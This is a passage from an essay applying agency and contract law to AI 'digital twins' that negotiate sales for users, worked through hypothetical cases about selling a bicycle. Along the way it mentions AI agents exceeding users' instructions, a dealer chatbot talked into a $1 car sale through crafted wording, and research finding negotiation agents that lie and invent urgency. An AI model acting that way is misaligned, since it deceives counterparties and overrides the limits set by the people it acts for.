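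The eighteenth-century Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui gives the same rule in *Of compacts made during the war, by subordinate powers*, and states its limits more clearly. An agent who stays within the power of his office binds his principal, even if he breaks private instructions. For example, a general can grant a short truce so that the two armies can bury their dead, and the truce holds even if his king had privately told him not to grant one. But the general can't make peace, because the power to fight a war doesn't include the power to end it. Without this rule, Burlamaqui argues, "we could never depend on engagements contracted by proxy". He makes an exception where a country's laws or customs differ and the other side knows them. A marketplace could create a similar exception by announcing that a sale isn't final if a twin sells below its user's floor.

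Hobbes and Grotius may disagree less than they seem to. Hobbes's chapter doesn't mention secret instructions, and he wants agents to prove their authority when asked. If Omar had asked, and Dana had sent him a note saying that the twin could sell at any price, the note would have been worthless if a secret minimum price could override it. Grotius binds the king only because the king gave the ambassador a letter. Neither lets Omar hold Dana to a sale on the twin's word alone. They differ most over who bears the risk when a buyer has seen some sign of authority but hasn't asked how far it goes. Hobbes leaves it with the buyer, and Grotius with the principal who gave the sign.

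### How apparent authority works

English and American courts ended up closer to Grotius's view. Barnes (2021) traces the doctrine of apparent authority to the nineteenth century and quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who wrote in an 1891 article that when a principal employs an agent, the public naturally understands the agent to have certain powers.

The definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) has three parts. In Case B they would be:

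1. Omar believes that the twin has authority to sell the bicycle for Dana.
2. His belief is reasonable.
3. His belief is traceable to Dana's manifestations, meaning what she has said or done.

Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, while apparent authority depends on what the other side reasonably believes. Apparent authority is therefore easier to apply to software, since Omar can certainly hold reasonable beliefs and it is doubtful whether a twin can. It still applies only by analogy, because the Restatement doesn't count programs as agents.

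The third condition protects Dana from strangers. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries, states that this kind of authority "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Otherwise a thief could sell Dana's bicycle just by claiming to be her friend.

Rasmusen (2004), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, describes an 1869 US Supreme Court case much like Dana's. A principal sent an agent to buy cotton at an average of 30 cents a pound and told him not to take ownership until the cotton reached Memphis. The agent bought 144 bales at 40 cents and took ownership immediately. Ninety burned before anyone could load them onto a boat. The court made the principal pay for the burnt cotton because the seller knew nothing of the instructions and couldn't practically have stopped to ask about them.

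Rasmusen explains that the agent appeared to have authority to pay the market price on typical terms. The seller would have had a weaker case if the agent had offered five times that price. Similarly, $260 is an ordinary price to reach by haggling over a bicycle worth $350 to the buyer, but Omar should have been suspicious if the twin had agreed to $26.

### What Dana showed Omar

Nobody yet knows how courts will apply this to ordinary people's AI agents. In 2026, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit listed it as an open question whether setting up and using an agent gives it apparent authority. The analysis below is an attempt to apply the Restatement's conditions to a twin.

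Dana must have given the twin access to her account, or it couldn't send messages from there. Giving access is her own act, but it shows only that she lets the twin write to buyers. People can let an assistant answer their email without letting the assistant sell their house. Access is better evidence that she lets the twin close sales if the marketplace has a separate permission for that and buyers know that a twin can't press "accept" without it.

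It matters who wrote a profile in Dana's name. If she described the twin as her sales agent, Omar can reasonably rely on that description. If the company that makes the product automatically labels every twin "authorised to sell", the label is the company's claim, and it is evidence about Dana only if she saw it and left it there.

Omar would have better evidence if he had bought a lamp from the twin in March and Dana had handed it over at the agreed price. By honouring her twin's sales, Dana gives buyers a reason to think the sales are final, and they can still have that reason after she changes her mind. Under the Restatement, apparent authority lasts until it is no longer reasonable for the other side to believe in it. In an example Rasmusen discusses, a firm dismisses its salesman but tells nobody, and he goes on making contracts. A customer who already knew him as the firm's salesman,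 or who saw his signed letter of appointment, can hold the firm to the contract, but one who had only his word can't. If Dana privately withdraws the twin's permission to sell after that March sale, Omar is like the customer who already knew the salesman.

If Dana publishes a limit of $300, Omar knows that $260 is outside the twin's authority, but she would weaken her position in the haggling. She could instead write that she confirms every sale. That would protect her without revealing the limit, though she would lose some of the convenience of having a twin.

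The twin might tell Omar, "I can go as low as $250." This is Dana's message if she told the twin to pass it on, and otherwise it is the agent's own claim. Omar can't tell which, because either would come from Dana's account in her style. If he were dealing with Priya, the friend who sold the bicycle while Dana was hiking, he would at least know that he was hearing Priya's account of her authority. Dana's listing may not help him tell either, because the twin could have written it, as the agents in Project Deal wrote theirs. Omar may reasonably believe that he has read a statement by Dana when she has never seen it.

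Omar's position is stronger if the twin passes itself off as Dana. In the English case *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), which Rasmusen also discusses, a firm of brewers took over a beer-house and kept the previous owner, Humble, as manager, with his name still over the door. They told him not to buy cigars. He bought some anyway, from a seller who thought Humble still owned the business, and the court made the brewers pay. If Omar thinks he is writing to Dana herself, he has no reason to ask what limits she has set. Dana would then have taken away the precaution that Hobbes expected someone in Omar's place to use, and it would be unfair of her to rely on a secret floor.

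### When Dana said nothing

A person can also be liable without having indicated that anyone has authority to act for her. Under the estoppel rule in section 2.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, she is liable to someone who justifiably changed their position for the worse because they believed that a deal was hers, if she caused that belief intentionally or carelessly. She is also liable if she knew about the belief, knew that people might act on it, and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it.

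In a 1927 case that Rasmusen cites, a club's secretary ordered supplies without the club's permission for a restaurant company in the club's building. The club regularly received copies of the bills and ignored them, so it couldn't later deny that the secretary was acting for it. Dana would be in a similar position if her phone told her on Thursday that the twin had sold the bicycle for $260 and she left it until the weekend. If Omar then booked his van on Friday, she could have saved him the $40 with a short message.

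According to Rasmusen, estoppel is weaker than a contract in two ways. Omar could recover only what he lost by relying on the deal, the $40 for the van, and not the $90 he would have gained on the bicycle. Also, only Omar could use estoppel, so if he found a cheaper bicycle elsewhere, Dana couldn't hold him to the sale.

### Who could prevent the mistake more cheaply?

Rasmusen thinks one idea explains most of these rules better than the legal categories do: the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided the mistake at the lowest cost. In his model, a good rule keeps down the sum of what the principal spends on preventing mistakes, what the other side spends on preventing them, and the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it causes.

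Suppose, using invented figures, that twins like Dana's sell below the floor in 5 of every 100 sales, and that each mistake costs someone $40. Dana gets $40 less than her floor if she must sell, and Omar wastes $40 on the van if she needn't. The average loss is then $2 per sale. Dana could turn on a price check that blocks any sale below $300, which takes a minute of her time, worth 50 cents. Omar could write to Dana and wait for her to confirm, which would cost him $3 for the delay and her $1 to answer.

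| Precaution | Cost of the precaution | Average loss from mistakes | Total per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Dana turns on the price check | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Omar asks Dana to confirm | $4.00 | $0 | $4.00 |

The loss should fall on Dana, because she'll then spend 50 cents to avoid losing $2, and the mistakes will stop. If Omar bore it instead, the mistakes would continue, since he wouldn't spend $3 to avoid losing $2 and Dana would have little reason to turn on the check.

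The result depends on the numbers. If Dana always replied within a minute, asking her might cost only a few cents, and Omar could avoid the mistake more cheaply than she could. But she uses a twin because she doesn't want to answer messages. Rasmusen makes a similar point about a bank that lent $250,000 to Antigua's ambassador to the United Nations, supposedly to refurbish the embassy. The ambassador invested it in a casino. The bank could have asked the Antiguan government whether he had permission to borrow, but one judge observed that foreign governments generally don't appreciate such questions.

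The calculation also treats all losses alike. The $40 that Dana misses out on goes to Omar, so together they are no poorer, whereas money spent on an unused van is wasted. If Dana always bears the loss, Omar also has no reason to be careful, even when the twin is obviously malfunctioning. Rasmusen accepts that putting the whole loss on one side has this drawback.

Unlimited liability could also discourage people from using twins. Grotius had the same worry about ship-owners, whom Roman law held liable for everything their captains agreed to. He preferred the Dutch rule, which limited claims against the owners to the value of the ship and its cargo.

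Dana's benefit from the twin may not be enough reason to make her pay, because Omar can benefit too. Rasmusen argues that an agent who makes trading cheaper helps both sides, and Omar gains if he can settle a price at midnight without waiting for Dana to wake up.

### Allocating a loss and making a promise

Even if Dana should bear the loss, it doesn't follow that she promised Omar the bicycle. Rasmusen takes his principle from tort law, which covers wrongs such as careless injuries. Someone can owe compensation for an injury without having promised anything, as with the stone from Dana's lawnmower. Burlamaqui's argument that it would be bad if nobody could depend on agents gives a reason to adopt a rule holding principals to their agents' deals, but, as Murphy would object, it doesn't show that Dana already owes Omar anything.

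Shiffrin's *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* gives more reasons to distinguish legal duties from moral ones. American law describes a contract as an enforceable promise, yet it often treats promises differently than morality does. If Dana refuses to hand over a bicycle she has promised Omar, a court will usually order her to pay money rather than deliver it. The court will also expect Omar to look for another bicycle, and won't compensate him for losses he could have avoided by finding one. Morally, Dana should deliver the bicycle, and if she has a good excuse for not doing so, she should normally find a replacement herself.

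In these examples, the law requires less of Dana than morality does. In Case B it may require more, a possibility Shiffrin discusses in a footnote. When part of a contract is ambiguous, a court has to settle on one meaning, and it sometimes makes the drafter bear the risk. Morally, two people who had made each other an ambiguous promise might instead have to admit that both readings were reasonable, and compromise. The stricter legal rules put the burden on whoever could better have protected themselves beforehand, and Shiffrin explains these rules by the need for clear, predictable answers.

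Apparent authority looks like the sort of rule her footnote describes, though the footnote isn't about agents, and her explanation is close to Rasmusen's. If that is right, a court could have good reason to hold Dana to the $260 sale even though Dana hadn't promised it.

Some legal scholars see even less connection between contracts and promises. *What's Morality Got To Do With It?*, a reply to Shiffrin, is sceptical that they share more than "a pun on the word 'promise'". Pratt (2008), in *Contract*, argues that people can make contracts without making promises. On such views, a legally binding sale is even weaker evidence that Dana gave her word. Another reply, *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, defends a closer connection, but it disputes Shiffrin's points about damages and about who must look for a replacement, which are questions that arise only once somebody is bound.

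Someone who thinks that promises bind because of the expectations they create could reply that apparent authority does more than allocate losses. As Shiffrin notes, American law uses the familiar idea that a person promises when she communicates an intention in a way that justifies the recipient in believing she has made a commitment. Apparent authority likewise requires that Dana's conduct give Omar a reasonable belief. On this view, if she led him to believe that the twin could sell the bicycle, she has in effect given him her word, and the floor makes no difference because she never let him know about it.

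This reply is convincing when Dana knew what she was leading Omar to expect. But apparent authority can also bind people who were only careless, whereas Scanlon's Principle F requires a promiser to give assurance knowingly and deliberately. Suppose a man at an auction waves to a friend, and the auctioneer reasonably takes it as a bid for a vase. The man caused the belief, and perhaps he should pay for the trouble of auctioning the vase again, but he hasn't promised to buy it. If he had waved knowing that the auctioneer would take it as a bid, however, he couldn't get out of buying the vase by saying that he had privately meant only to greet his friend.

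Grotius separates the two in the same way. Someone who expresses himself carelessly must repair any damage another person suffers as a result, but he owes this because of the harm he caused, not because of the promise.

### Whether Dana must sell at $260

Whether Dana owes Omar the bicycle therefore depends on what she knowingly led him to expect. If her listing said "Agree a price with my twin and come and collect it", she must sell it to him for $260, because she told buyers that she would honour the price and told only the twin about the floor. We would say the same if she had sent Omar to settle the price with Priya, and Priya had forgotten the floor.

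Dana might object that she wrote the listing only because she thought the twin would keep to $300. Grotius himself holds that a promise loses its force if the promiser made it on a false supposition. His example, from Cicero, is a father who promises to leave his property to his nephew after hearing a false report that his son is dead. But the nephew could presumably see that the promise depended on the son's death, while Dana hid the floor from Omar to get a better price. If she knew the software might make mistakes, she was also taking a chance. The woman who sold her painting by sealed bids would likewise have to accept a highest bid lower than she had privately expected, unless she had announced a minimum.

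If Dana told buyers only that the twin answers questions, she hasn't promised to sell at $260. Omar relied on the twin's word without knowing whether it had authority to make deals for her, and Hobbes warned that people who do this act at their own risk.

What she owes is harder to decide if she wrote nothing about the twin but had honoured its sale of the lamp in March. If she realised Omar would take this to mean that the twin's deals were final, and left the twin running so that he could rely on it, she has given her word through her conduct and owes him the bicycle. If this never occurred to her, she was at most careless. A court might still find apparent authority, but morally she may refuse to sell at $260, as long as she tells Omar promptly and makes up for any harm her carelessness caused.

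This makes Omar's claim to the bicycle depend on what Dana realised, which is as hidden from him as the floor was. She also has a reason to say she never thought of it. A court may therefore do better to ask only what Omar could reasonably believe. But Dana knows what she realised, and if she expected him to rely on the twin, his inability to prove it doesn't release her.

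## When may the user disavow a surprising deal?

In Case C, Dana's twin agrees to sell the bicycle to Omar for $320 and adds that Dana will give him weekly cycling lessons for a year. If her listing invited buyers only to agree a price with the twin, she has promised nothing about lessons. But if the listing said, "My twin can settle the terms with you," the lessons are one of the terms they settled, and Dana gave no instruction against them. She now wants to disavow them, which means refusing to be bound by what the twin agreed in her name.

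On the broadest reading of her listing, the user can't disavow the deal. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a proposal by a writer named Oliver, who holds that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is offering to deal on whatever terms the program offers. The firm asks whether people who use such programs are handing them a blank cheque. Even a blank cheque has limits, since a plumber who is given one may not fill in ten times her bill. But it is hard to say where the limits lie when nobody has discussed them.

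### Terms that people sign unread

People agreed to terms they hadn't read long before there were digital twins. Someone who hires a car, for example, signs several pages of small print. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that she specifically agrees only to the few terms she discussed, such as the price and the dates, and to the broad type of transaction. She gives "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, as long as it isn't unreasonable or indecent and doesn't undermine the terms she discussed. That assent covers a fee for returning the car late, but not a clause that commits her to buying the car.

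The American Law Institute adopted a similar test in section 211(3) of its Restatement (Second) of Contracts, published in 1981. A term is not part of the agreement if the company has reason to believe that the customer wouldn't have signed had she known it was there. A comment on the section lists some signs of this, such as that the term is bizarre or oppressive, undoes something the two sides negotiated, or defeats the main purpose of the deal. Section 305c of the German Civil Code excludes clauses in standard terms that are so unusual in the circumstances that the customer need not expect them. A person who buys a coffee machine, for instance, need not expect the small print to sign her up for monthly coffee deliveries.

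The moral idea behind all three is that a person can agree in general to terms she hasn't seen, but her agreement has limits that the other side can recognise without knowing her private thoughts. The company doesn't need to know anything about this particular customer to see that she didn't come to buy a coffee subscription.

In Case C, the coffee company wrote the surprising clause and wants to profit from it, whereas here the lessons came from Dana's side. Omar is therefore much less to blame than the company. German law also favours the party who didn't supply a standard term when that term is unclear, which here would be Omar, but a year of weekly lessons isn't unclear. Dana is worse placed than the coffee company's customer in one way, because the customer could have read the form before signing and Dana had nothing to read until the deal was done. The analogy still seems to hold where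 it matters, because what Dana agreed to in advance depends on what she and Omar could both understand by "the terms" of a bicycle sale, whoever proposed the extra term.

### Rules written for machines

Lawmakers' advisers have tried to draw the same boundary for software. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for the legislatures that might copy it. Under Article 7, an action by an automated system counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way of deciding. The fact that an outcome was unexpected is not enough by itself to change this. Article 8 then makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party can't rely on the action if two conditions both hold:

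1. The person using the system "could not reasonably have expected the action".
2. The other party "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that this person didn't expect it.

According to the guide, the article starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of what it produces. The first condition concerns what Dana could reasonably have expected, not what she actually expected. The second is met if Omar knew, or if he failed to notice what a reasonable buyer would have noticed. The article can also remove one term from a contract and leave the rest in place.

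The lessons meet both conditions. Dana had no reason to expect them from a program she asked to sell a bicycle. If lessons cost $30 each, a year of them is worth about $1,500, nearly five times the price of the bicycle, so Omar should have realised that she might not know about them. Case B does not meet the second condition, because Omar could not tell that $260 was below her floor.

Because both conditions are necessary, a user can be bound by a term that surprises her badly. Suppose Dana's twin includes the bicycle's brass bell, which belonged to her grandfather. She would never have included it, but bicycles usually come with their bells, and Omar can't know that this one was her grandfather's. She should let him have it, because she told him that the twin could settle the terms and it was up to her to mention the bell.

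Gilbert + Tobin doubts that the first condition will work well, because with AI "the unexpected is to be expected". If everyone knows that language models say strange things, perhaps Dana could have expected anything. But knowing that something odd may happen doesn't mean she could have expected this particular deal. Someone who lends a car to a careless friend can expect a scratch, but she couldn't have expected him to enter it in a race. And if Dana should have expected oddities, so should Omar, which gives him more reason to check an odd offer.

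The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that proposes legal reforms, adopted its own model rules in April 2025 for consumers who use a digital assistant to deal with businesses. The rules would cover a twin that buys from a shop but not Dana's sale to Omar. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. Article 6 requires the assistant's supplier to let the consumer confirm deals, object to them, or opt out entirely.

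The summary of Article 22 mentions no condition about what the business could have noticed. If expectations are the only test, a consumer whose assistant orders forty light bulbs might be able to disavow the order even though the shop had no reason to question it. At the webinar, law professor Sophia Tang raised a concern about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. A legislature might still choose such a rule because shops can absorb the cost of a few unwanted light bulbs more easily than consumers can. That is a reason to protect consumers, but it doesn't show that the consumer's promise had a limit that the shop ignored.

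Neither set of rules binds anyone until a legislature adopts it. UNCITRAL put Article 8 in square brackets to mark it as optional, because many of the drafters thought existing law on mistakes was enough. The UN General Assembly recommended the model law to states in December 2024, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another model text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL laws. But in a May 2026 working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) still expected that legislation on either model "will likely take time".

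Their draft offers businesses the quicker solution of writing the rules into their own contracts or into the terms of an online marketplace. It notes that "unexpected outcome" has no commonly understood meaning, and proposes three alternative definitions. Suppose Dana and Omar's marketplace adopted one of them.

| An outcome is unexpected if it ... | Case B: $260, below a secret floor | Case C: a year of lessons |
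|---|---|---|
| falls outside the limits or purposes stated in the contract | No, unless the marketplace's terms refer to users' floors | Yes, if the terms cover only the sale of goods |
| is something the parties could not reasonably expect | Probably not | Yes |
| departs from the limits or objectives that the user set | Yes | Unclear, since Dana set no rule about services |

Two businesses could fairly agree to any of these in advance, because each would know what it was accepting. Without such an agreement, the definition based on the user's own settings would be a poor guide to what Dana owes. Under that definition, she would be released from the $260 because of a floor that Omar couldn't see, but might still be bound to give the lessons, even though he could see they were strange.

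### When trades at 250 times the market price stood

The best-known court decision on a surprising automated deal, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), seems to point the other way. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely by himself. The software calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange. Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency) so that it could keep running when there were too few orders.

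In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which then stopped supplying the exchange with orders. The exchange's system calculated that two traders might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

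Quoine argued that the law can undo a contract if one party made a basic mistake and the other knew or should have known it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the majority of the court considered what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so the only knowledge behind B2C2's price was his. The judges asked whether he had set the price when he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

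They decided that he wasn't. He had mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought that the two traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades. It refused to imagine what the parties would have said if they had met face to face, because they had chosen to trade in a way that let nobody check the terms before a trade went through. So the trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

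One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, writing that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was clear here, because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought the court should let the trades be undone, since nobody else had yet acquired the bitcoin and B2C2 would have lost only a windfall.

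The majority's problem arises if Omar also leaves the bargaining to an AI agent, because he then learns about the lessons only after the deal is made. If he reads the twin's messages himself, it doesn't arise, because he sees the offer of lessons before he accepts it. Looking for a programmer wouldn't help much, since nobody at the company that made Dana's twin decided that it should offer cycling lessons. The Singapore Court of Appeal also stressed that it was dealing with deterministic programs, so its reasoning may not extend to a language model.

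Mance's question is also better for deciding what Dana morally owes. A court has to decide whether a contract formed at the moment of the trade. But if Omar reads the transcript, realises that Dana can't have meant to offer the lessons, and demands them anyway, he is insisting on something he knows she never gave him. The fact that he was asleep when his agent accepted doesn't justify his demand.

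The majority's point about the last look is still a good reply to a user who dislikes a price. Dana chose to have a bicycle sold without checking the deal first, so she can't demand that check now. But she didn't agree to accept any deal whatsoever. The majority itself says the traders were content with what their programs did, at least while the programs stayed within their set limits.

### Terms that Dana never left to the twin

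Dana's best objection to the lessons is that she never left that kind of term to the twin. Selling a bicycle involves agreeing on a price, a pickup time, a way to pay, and perhaps whether the lights and lock are included. If the twin had promised that Dana would raise the saddle or spend ten minutes explaining the gears, she should do it even if she had never thought of it, because sellers usually do that sort of thing. Teaching the buyer to ride every week for a year goes well beyond what selling a bicycle usually involves.

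The boundary can move depending on what Omar can see. If Dana is a cycling coach and her profile says that the twin also takes bookings, Omar can reasonably think that the lessons are a genuine offer to win his business. The same is true if her listing says "bike for sale, lessons possible". But if she had only told a friend that she was thinking of taking up coaching, the lessons would still be outside anything she had communicated to Omar.

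A user could abuse this objection by dividing terms into kinds too finely. Dana might say that prices below $300 are a different kind of term from ordinary prices, and that she left only ordinary prices to the twin. That would bring back the secret floor. She can disavow a term on this ground only if the other side could have recognised that it was of a different kind, as Omar could with the lessons.

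Sometimes the other side knows something that makes an ordinary term surprising. Suppose Dana's twin offers a free check of the brakes in August. Most buyers could accept this without question, but Omar knows that Dana is moving to Chile in June. He can see that she wouldn't have agreed to the offer, so he can't hold her to it. A stranger who didn't know about the move could, even if Dana had told all her friends.

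If Omar only suspects that something is wrong, he could message Dana to ask whether she really means to teach him. Asking would take him a minute, plus perhaps a day's wait for a reply, and the lessons are worth far more than the bicycle. If he decides not to ask in case she says no, he has recognised that the deal may go beyond what she would agree to and hopes to get it anyway. The Singapore Court of Appeal treats shutting one's eyes to the obvious in this way as actual knowledge, and it seems morally no better than knowing.

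### Promises of personal service

With a principal's permission, an agent can commit her to work she must do herself, as a singer's manager does. Dana therefore cannot disavow the lessons merely because they require her own time and effort. Common-law courts usually award money rather than order people to perform personal services, but a singer who refuses to sing still breaks her promise.

Dana's permission has to be clearer when the twin promises her personal service. If the twin sells her bicycle too cheaply, she only loses some money. If it commits her to fifty Saturday mornings, other people will decide how she spends part of her life, and paying to get out of it would still break the promise. People don't normally hand over that decision by saying "settle the terms". So when an agent offers its user's labour or company, the other side should want some sign of permission from the user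 herself. The Project Deal employee whose agent offered a day with her dog would have given such a sign if she had told colleagues that the dog was available.

If Dana doesn't have to give the lessons, she and Omar still have to decide what happens to the sale. Section 306 of the German Civil Code generally keeps the rest of a contract in force when a surprising clause is removed. That seems fair if Omar accepted $320 before the twin mentioned lessons. But if he refused to go above $290 until the twin offered them, the extra $30 was for the lessons. Dana can't refuse to teach him and still insist on the higher price, so Omar should be free to walk away. If he would rather have the bicycle alone at $320, she should sell it to him, because she left the price to the twin and $320 is above her floor.

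### Tricking the twin

Manipulation can release Dana even from an ordinary term. Suppose Omar gets the twin to lower the price to $305 by lying that the manufacturer has recalled the frame. The price is above Dana's floor, and she might well have accepted it from an honest buyer. She may still refuse to sell, as she could if Omar had lied to her in person, because her promise to honour the twin's terms doesn't cover terms obtained by manipulation.

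Some tricks would only work on software. Gilbert + Tobin describes a man who persuaded an American car dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car, after feeding it a line about its offers being binding. He found words that made the program produce the answer he wanted, without really deceiving it about the car or himself, and without giving it any reason to sell so cheaply. No salesperson would have accepted. A price obtained this way is no evidence of what the dealer was prepared to sell for, and the buyer knows this.

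Tactics that lie between this and ordinary haggling are harder to classify. Omar may ask six times for a discount, wait until the last day of the month, or truthfully say that he is a student. A human seller would have to put up with all of these. If he has read online that this brand of twin always drops its price when a buyer mentions a funeral, he may mention a funeral only if there is one. Inventing one is a lie, even though a flaw in the program makes the lie work so well.

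Omar's own AI agent might also lie without his knowledge. Pan and colleagues found that agents in simulated negotiations made false statements and invented urgency. Omar isn't to blame for a lie he didn't know about, but because he sent the agent to bargain for him, he can't fairly keep what he gained from the lie once he finds out. If a friend had told Dana the same lie on his behalf, she could refuse to sell, even if Omar hadn't asked the friend to lie.

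### Why a bad price isn't enough

A merely disappointing price is the weakest reason to disavow a deal. Dana left the price to the twin, so it is a kind of term she had considered. Omar can't recognise a low price as a mistake, because buyers hope for low prices and sellers accept them for many reasons. Dana also accepted the risk of a low price in exchange for not having to haggle. Such results are fairly common. Gilbert + Tobin reports a study in which AI agents shopping for a phone spent well over the user's maximum about 10% of the time, and nearly 20% when the budget was in the middle of the range.

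A promise also doesn't stop being binding just because the promiser could have done better. If Dana agreed to $320 herself and saw a similar bicycle sell for $400 the next day, she would still be bound to sell for $320. The same is true if her twin agreed to that price, provided she had told Omar that the twin could settle the terms.

An absurd price may let the user disavow a deal, but only because it shows the other side that something has gone wrong. In the 1939 English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, sellers who had been negotiating over hare skins by the piece offered them by the pound at a similar figure. There were about three skins to a pound, so the offer was roughly a third of the proper price. The court refused to enforce the sale because the buyer must have realised that the offer was a mistake. Yet the deal in *Quoine* stood even though the price was wrong by a factor of 250.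 The courts were asking what the party who gained from the mistake knew, and the size of the error was only evidence of that.

If Dana's twin agrees to sell the bicycle for $3.20, Omar should assume that a decimal point is misplaced, but at $260 he has no reason to. Somewhere between those prices, perhaps around $100, a careful buyer would start to wonder whether the bicycle was damaged or stolen, or whether the software had broken down, and would ask.

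### Objecting in time

Even if the twin's offer of lessons didn't bind Dana at first, she can approve it later. Lawyers call this ratification. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal ratifies a deal by saying she accepts it, or by acting in a way that lets others reasonably assume she does. She normally has to know the important facts at the time. If Dana reads the transcript and writes "See you on Saturday for the first lesson!", she has made Omar a promise of her own, so morally it no longer matters what the twin had permission to do.

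Dana's silence can count as agreement if she knows about the deal. A company can't sell you a magazine by writing that it will treat your silence as a yes, but Dana sent the twin to deal with Omar, and he is waiting to hear only if something is wrong. If she reads about the lessons on Monday, knows that he is turning down a Saturday job to take them, and says nothing for three weeks because she hasn't decided, he can fairly take her silence as agreement. If she hasn't opened the app, her silence isn't agreement, though she may still be at fault for sending out a twin and never checking what it did.

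How quickly Dana should object depends on how soon Omar is likely to act. A day may be too long if he is about to hire a van, and a week may be fine if the lessons start in spring. Under the European Law Institute's objection model, a service could settle this by sending the user each deal and giving her a fixed time to refuse it. Silence would then mean acceptance because both sides had been told so beforehand. But objecting quickly isn't itself a reason to disavow a deal. Quoine cancelled the trades within a day and still lost. If Dana backs out only because she dislikes a fair price of $320, she breaks her promise even if she tells Omar within the hour.

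Keeping the benefit can also count as acceptance. Suppose Dana knows about the lessons, takes Omar's $320 and lets him take the bicycle, and then writes that she never agreed to teach anyone. She let him pay on terms she was planning to reject, so she has accepted them. If she had read only the price in the app's notification, she would have accepted the sale but not the lessons, and on learning of them she should offer to take the bicycle back. She could also give Omar one lesson out of kindness without taking on the other fifty-one, as long as she makes this clear.

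### Keeping the good deals and dropping the bad ones

The main objection to letting users disavow surprising deals is that it gives them an unfair advantage. Dana can let her twin negotiate, see what deal it makes, and claim to be surprised by any terms she doesn't like. Suppose the twin sells to Omar for $320, and the next day another buyer offers Dana $350. If she can find something odd in Omar's deal, she can disavow it and make $30 more, leaving Omar with nothing.

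This is not a strong objection, because Dana's own surprise isn't enough. Her reason has to be something that Omar could have recognised when he made the deal, or that he brought about by deceiving the twin. A better offer from someone else meets neither condition. Whether she now regrets the sale also makes no difference. The lessons were outside what she left to the twin, even if the bicycle turned out to be worth only $200 and she is delighted with the price.

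The Restatement also requires a principal to ratify the whole of a transaction or none of it. Applied strictly, this would mean that Dana couldn't accept the sale and reject the lessons. That is right when Omar paid more to get the lessons, because it stops her from keeping only the part of the exchange that suits her. It seems too strict when the twin added the lessons after the price was settled, because her promise already covered the sale and she didn't need to ratify it.

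Dana does keep one advantage, since she can agree to teach Omar or refuse, as she prefers, while he has to wait for her answer. But this does him little harm, because he had never met her and had no good reason to count on the lessons until she told him she would give them.

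## Do concessions bind before the deal is closed?

In Case D, Dana's twin offers Omar the bicycle for $310 and says it will hold that price until Friday. Dana reads the message on Thursday, before Omar has replied, and wants to withdraw. They have not yet agreed to a sale, so what she owes him depends on what kind of statement the twin's message was. A useful starting point is what she would owe him if she had written the message herself.

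### Five things people say while bargaining

| What Dana writes | What it is | What she owes Omar before there is a deal |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm hoping to sell it this weekend." | A statement of present intention | The truth about her plans |
| "You can have it for $310." | An offer | To sell at $310 if he accepts before she withdraws |
| "I'll hold that price until Friday." | A promise to keep an offer open | To leave the offer open until Friday |
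| "OK, $310, but we still have to sort out the trailer." | Agreement on one point in an unfinished package | Not to reopen the price without a reason |
| "I can't go below $300." | Disclosure of a limit | The truth about her limit |

When Dana says she intends to sell the bicycle, she tells Omar about her plans without giving him any say over them. If she decides on Friday to keep it, she hasn't broken a promise, though she lied if she never meant to sell.

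An offer gives Omar more, because he can turn it into a sale by saying yes. Dana hasn't said how long the offer will last, so she can withdraw it by telling him, but not by privately changing her mind.

When Dana adds that she'll hold the price until Friday, she makes a promise about the offer that binds her even before a sale. Omar gets time to look at other bicycles without worrying about losing this price. If Dana could withdraw as long as she warned him first, her promise would add nothing to the plain offer.

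English law lets a person withdraw an offer before it is accepted, even if she promised to keep it open, unless she was given something in return for that promise. In June 1874, John Dodds offered George Dickinson some property for £800, with a postscript that the offer was "to be left over until Friday". On Thursday he sold it to someone else. Dickinson heard about the sale and then tried to accept. Australian Contract Law's *Dickinson v Dodds* explains that the Court of Appeal held he was too late because he already knew Dodds no longer intended to sell to him. E-lawresources' *Dickinson v Dodds (1876) 2 Ch D 463* adds that Dodds had no legal duty to wait until Friday because Dickinson had given nothing in return for the promise.

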